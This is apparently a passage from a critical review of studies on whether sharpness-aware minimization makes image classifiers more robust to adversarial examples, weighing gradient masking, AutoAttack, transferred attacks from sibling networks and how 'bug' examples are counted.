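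Some gradient masking could remain, because even AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report one combined figure for its four attacks, so the contribution of Square Attack, which works without gradients, is unknown. They also test Pixle, another gradient-free attack, but it is not a good substitute because it makes large changes to a few pixels. Running Square Attack alone with many queries would be a cleaner check. However, SAM adds no random or non-differentiable step to the finished network, so there is no obvious component that a standard attack would fail to handle.

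### Transferred attacks

An attacker without access to a network can look for adversarial examples on a similar network and try them on the target. Crawford and colleagues tested a version of this that searches for the smallest successful perturbation. It took its gradients from the sibling networks and used the target only to check whether the perturbation worked.

On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ∞ perturbation needed was 3.3/255 for both the SGD and SAM networks, and 13/255 for an adversarially trained one. On SVHN, it was 5.4/255 for SGD and 4.8/255 for SAM, a small difference compared with the variation around each average. Crawford and colleagues conclude that SAM does not make the features themselves more robust, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues proposed.

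The transferred attacks also give no sign of gradient masking. If the SAM network's own gradients were misleading, attacks using other networks' gradients might do better. But direct PGD fooled the SAM network on more than 92% of CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation of 3/255, which is smaller than the transferred attack needed on average. However, the SAM network's siblings were also trained with SAM, so they could share any masking.

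Using different siblings to attack the SAM and SGD targets also makes the comparison between them less fair. *Going Further* (2023) found that adversarial examples made on SAM-trained networks transfer to other networks significantly better than those made on SGD-trained networks, particularly when SAM's radius is unusually large. The SAM target may therefore have faced a more effective attack than the SGD target, which could hide a gain in robustness. Attacking both targets from the same set of SGD-trained networks would remove this problem.

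The same finding makes the count of bugs harder to interpret, because Crawford and colleagues classify an adversarial example as a bug if it fails to affect sibling networks. If SAM makes independently trained networks more alike, fewer adversarial examples will count as bugs, even if the attacked network has as many weaknesses as before. This cannot explain the rise in robust accuracy at 1/255, but it could make SAM's protection look more specific to bugs than it is.
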